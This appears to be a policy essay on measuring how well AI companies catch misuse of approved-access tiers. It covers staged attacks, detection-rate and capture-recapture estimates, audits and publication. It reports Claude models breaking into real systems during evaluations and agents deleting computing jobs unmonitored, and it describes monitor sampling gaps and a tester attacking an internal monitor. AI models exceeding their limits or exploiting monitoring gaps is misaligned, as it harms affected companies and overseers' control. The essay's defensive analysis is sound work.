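For example, the AI company could invent a testing firm with a plausible application, a seat list and three months of ordinary work. One of the firm's "testers" then attacks a logistics company that isn't on its list of registered tests. This target is a fake, made up of a few machines that the AI company owns and has cut off from the internet. Somebody should check that isolation before every run, since misconfigured tests have let Claude models into real companies' systems. Only two or three senior people know about the exercise, and one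 of them steps in before a reviewer calls the police. Afterwards, staff destroy any exploit the model wrote and label the case as a test.

In other tests, testers could use a key from an unfamiliar device, share one login among three people, or spread an attack over 45 days. In at least one test, the suspect should be the customer's own security contact, which tests the reviewers more than the software. Where customers review their own alerts, the company needs a few real customers to host a test, and a second contact outside each customer's security team needs to agree to it.

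Some of the tests should use legitimate work, because otherwise a system that suspends everyone would get a perfect score. Staff could do work that looks strange but has valid paperwork, and see whether reviewers clear it.

If the system catches 14 of 20 staged attacks, its estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 88%. A company that confirmed seven real cases in a year would then estimate that there were about 10 in total, or between 8 and 15 using the ends of that interval.

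The true detection rate is probably lower than the tests suggest, because staff tend to copy cases they have seen, and real offenders may be more careful. Having an outsider attack the monitoring of an access tier could help. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes how a staff member at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors AI use inside Anthropic. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

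### Delays, confirmed flags and appeals

The company should measure separately how long misuse continues before it is flagged and how long it then takes to restrict access. In the Mythos Preview leak, the first delay was about two weeks and the second was 90 minutes, so Anthropic would have appeared to handle the leak very quickly if it had published only its response time. At Trenchant, the delays were 30 months and 10 months.

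Detection times from real cases make detection look faster than it is because they leave out misuse that nobody has found yet. The bias is worst in a new programme such as Anthropic's, where any misuse found by early December can have lasted about two months at most. Staged tests avoid this bias, provided the company counts the attacks it missed.

The share of flags that reviewers confirm shows how much legitimate work the company is disrupting. But a company can raise that share by flagging only the most blatant activity, and it will then miss more misuse. The company should therefore report the share alongside the results of the staged tests, and list unresolved flags separately so that nobody can count them as false.

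Successful appeals can reveal wrongful penalties. Across all its users, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of appeals, up from 3% a year earlier. More of the bans may have been wrong, or reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. The mix of banned accounts has probably also changed, since Anthropic banned more than 16 times as many as a year earlier. The figures don't separate approved users from everyone else.

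If outsiders are the first to notice most cases of misuse, the monitoring is probably weak. Suppose a company's own systems first spotted 3 of its 15 confirmed cases, while customers, victims and journalists reported the other 12. There would very likely be more cases that neither the company nor any outsider noticed. A company could raise the share it detects itself by being difficult to contact, so it should also publish how many tips it received. Anthropic accepts reports through a disclosure form, a safety email address and bug bounty programmes. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) already distinguishes the company's own detection from users' reports for the services it covers, so recording who noticed first shouldn't be much extra work.

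### Estimating the cases that nobody found

A company with two separate ways of finding misuse can estimate how many cases both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

Suppose automated monitoring finds 12 misusing accounts in a year, audits and tips find 10, and 4 accounts are on both lists. Monitoring found 4 of the 10 accounts on the second list, which suggests that it catches about 40% of all misusers. If 12 accounts are 40% of the total, the total is 30:

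12 × 10 / 4 = 30

The two lists contain 18 different accounts between them, so about 12 were missed.

This calculation assumes that the two methods are independent, meaning that a misusing account caught by one is no more likely to be caught by the other. In practice, both methods will tend to catch the same careless people. Suppose there are actually 60 misusers. Thirty are careless, and monitoring catches 40% of them while audits and tips catch a third. The other 30 are careful, and neither method ever catches them. The company would still expect monitoring to catch 12, audits and tips to catch 10, and 4 to be caught by both, so it would still estimate a total of 30. That estimate implies that 12 misusers were missed, when the actual number is 42.

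The company can also create an overlap by accident if auditors choose accounts that monitoring has already flagged. The lists will then share too many names, and the estimate will be too low. The second list should therefore include only accounts found through random audits or through tips that arrived independently of a flag. Closing accounts makes the estimate too high, because an account that monitoring shut down in March won't appear in a June audit unless the auditors also sample closed accounts.

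Even if the two methods are independent, the numbers are too small for a precise estimate. If 5 accounts had been on both lists, the estimate would have been 24, and if 3 had been, it would have been 40. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from 19 to about 90, so the company might have missed anywhere from one misuser to more than 70. It could pool several years of data to narrow the interval, but that wouldn't reveal the careful offenders whom neither method can catch.

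I'd use the estimate mainly as a warning. If it is well above the number of confirmed cases, the company has a problem, but a low estimate doesn't rule one out.

### What outsiders can check today

Outsiders have very little evidence of whether the system catches misuse. In its September misuse report, Anthropic said that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and that safeguards greatly reduce what the model can do in harmful cyber work. But some of those safeguards are lower for approved users, and the report only covers a period before the tiered programme opened.

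According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August risk report, that report formally rates the risk from biological and chemical weapons but not from offensive cyber work, which is what most approved users do. The commentary also reports that Anthropic has seen attackers use a compromised account or key against the customer's own systems, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. Nobody can calculate a detection rate without knowing how many attacks Anthropic missed.

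The report gives much more detail about monitoring inside Anthropic. One monitor reads all the extended-thinking output from common agent set-ups, while another reads only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. According to the commentary, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, a random sample has an 18% chance of including at least one of 100 harmful requests. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has expanded monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

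In another incident, agents working for an Anthropic employee deleted many computing jobs. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use nor the agents, and Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the damage. The company thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious problem through monitoring, because it didn't notice Claude breaking into real systems during evaluations until it did a large retrospective review. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked which models, dates and kinds of evaluation the review had covered, and whether it had found every incident. The review had missed one, so these were the right questions, and they are also worth asking about any count of misuse by approved users.

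Outside reviewers have mostly examined what AI models might do on their own. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version. METR (2026) later reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute's investigation in October examined how Mythos 5 itself behaved. None of this work measured how well a company catches customers who misuse their access, but companies could let outsiders measure this, as shown by METR being allowed to see confidential material.

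### The auditors due by 31 December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 "to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by then.

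The promise comes from an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the auditor is supposed to assess whether a company's controls are working. Those controls should monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and deployment. They should also stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways.

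This remit doesn't explicitly include customer misuse. An auditor could reasonably include it, because approved users work with deployed models in the fields the accord names. But the wording is mainly about models that behave unexpectedly. When a dishonest tester tells a model to break into a bank and it obeys, the model has done what its user intended. An auditor who checked only for unexpected behaviour might never look at the records of an access tier.

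The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord leaves open whether the commitments will later become law. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline. A company that runs an access tier could settle the question of scope itself by stating in the auditor's contract that the audit covers the tier and that the auditor may run staged tests without warning the reviewers.

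### Figures a company could publish

A company could publish a short table once a year for each tier.

| Figure | What it helps readers judge | How to limit the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Approved organisations and seats | How common confirmed misuse is | Round the numbers |
| Share of activity that monitoring covers | Whether a low count means anything | Give one percentage per tier |
| Confirmed misuse, stolen accounts and unresolved cases | The scale of the known problem | Write "fewer than five" for small counts |
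| Cases first noticed by outsiders | How much the company relies on tips | Don't say who gave the tip |
| Staged attacks run and caught | The detection rate | Leave out the scenarios |
| Time to flag, and from flag to restriction | How long an offender can act | Use broad bands, such as "one to four weeks" |
| Suspensions, appeals and successful appeals | How often honest users suffer | Combine small tiers |

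Publishing small counts can reveal whose access was revoked, because a tier may have only a few dozen customers. If a company reports one revocation and everybody in the profession knows which testing firm suddenly stopped using the model, they can identify the firm. Delaying publication by six months and leaving out the customer's industry would make that less likely.

Some security staff will object that publishing even totals helps attackers. If the published detection rate were 40% and the typical delay three weeks, a dishonest professional would know that the odds were good and how long they had. They could also use figures for each tier to choose which one to apply for. The objection is serious, particularly to publishing precise times and results for individual scenarios.

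However, secrecy also protects companies with poor controls, and the company with the worst figures has the best excuse for hiding them. Publishing a high detection rate might also deter professionals who have careers to lose. A reasonable compromise is to give the auditor everything and let the company delay publishing a bad result for up to six months while it fixes the problem. The auditor would then state publicly whether anything withheld would change a reader's conclusions. METR made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report*, saying that, except where the report noted otherwise, the redactions contained nothing important to its conclusions.
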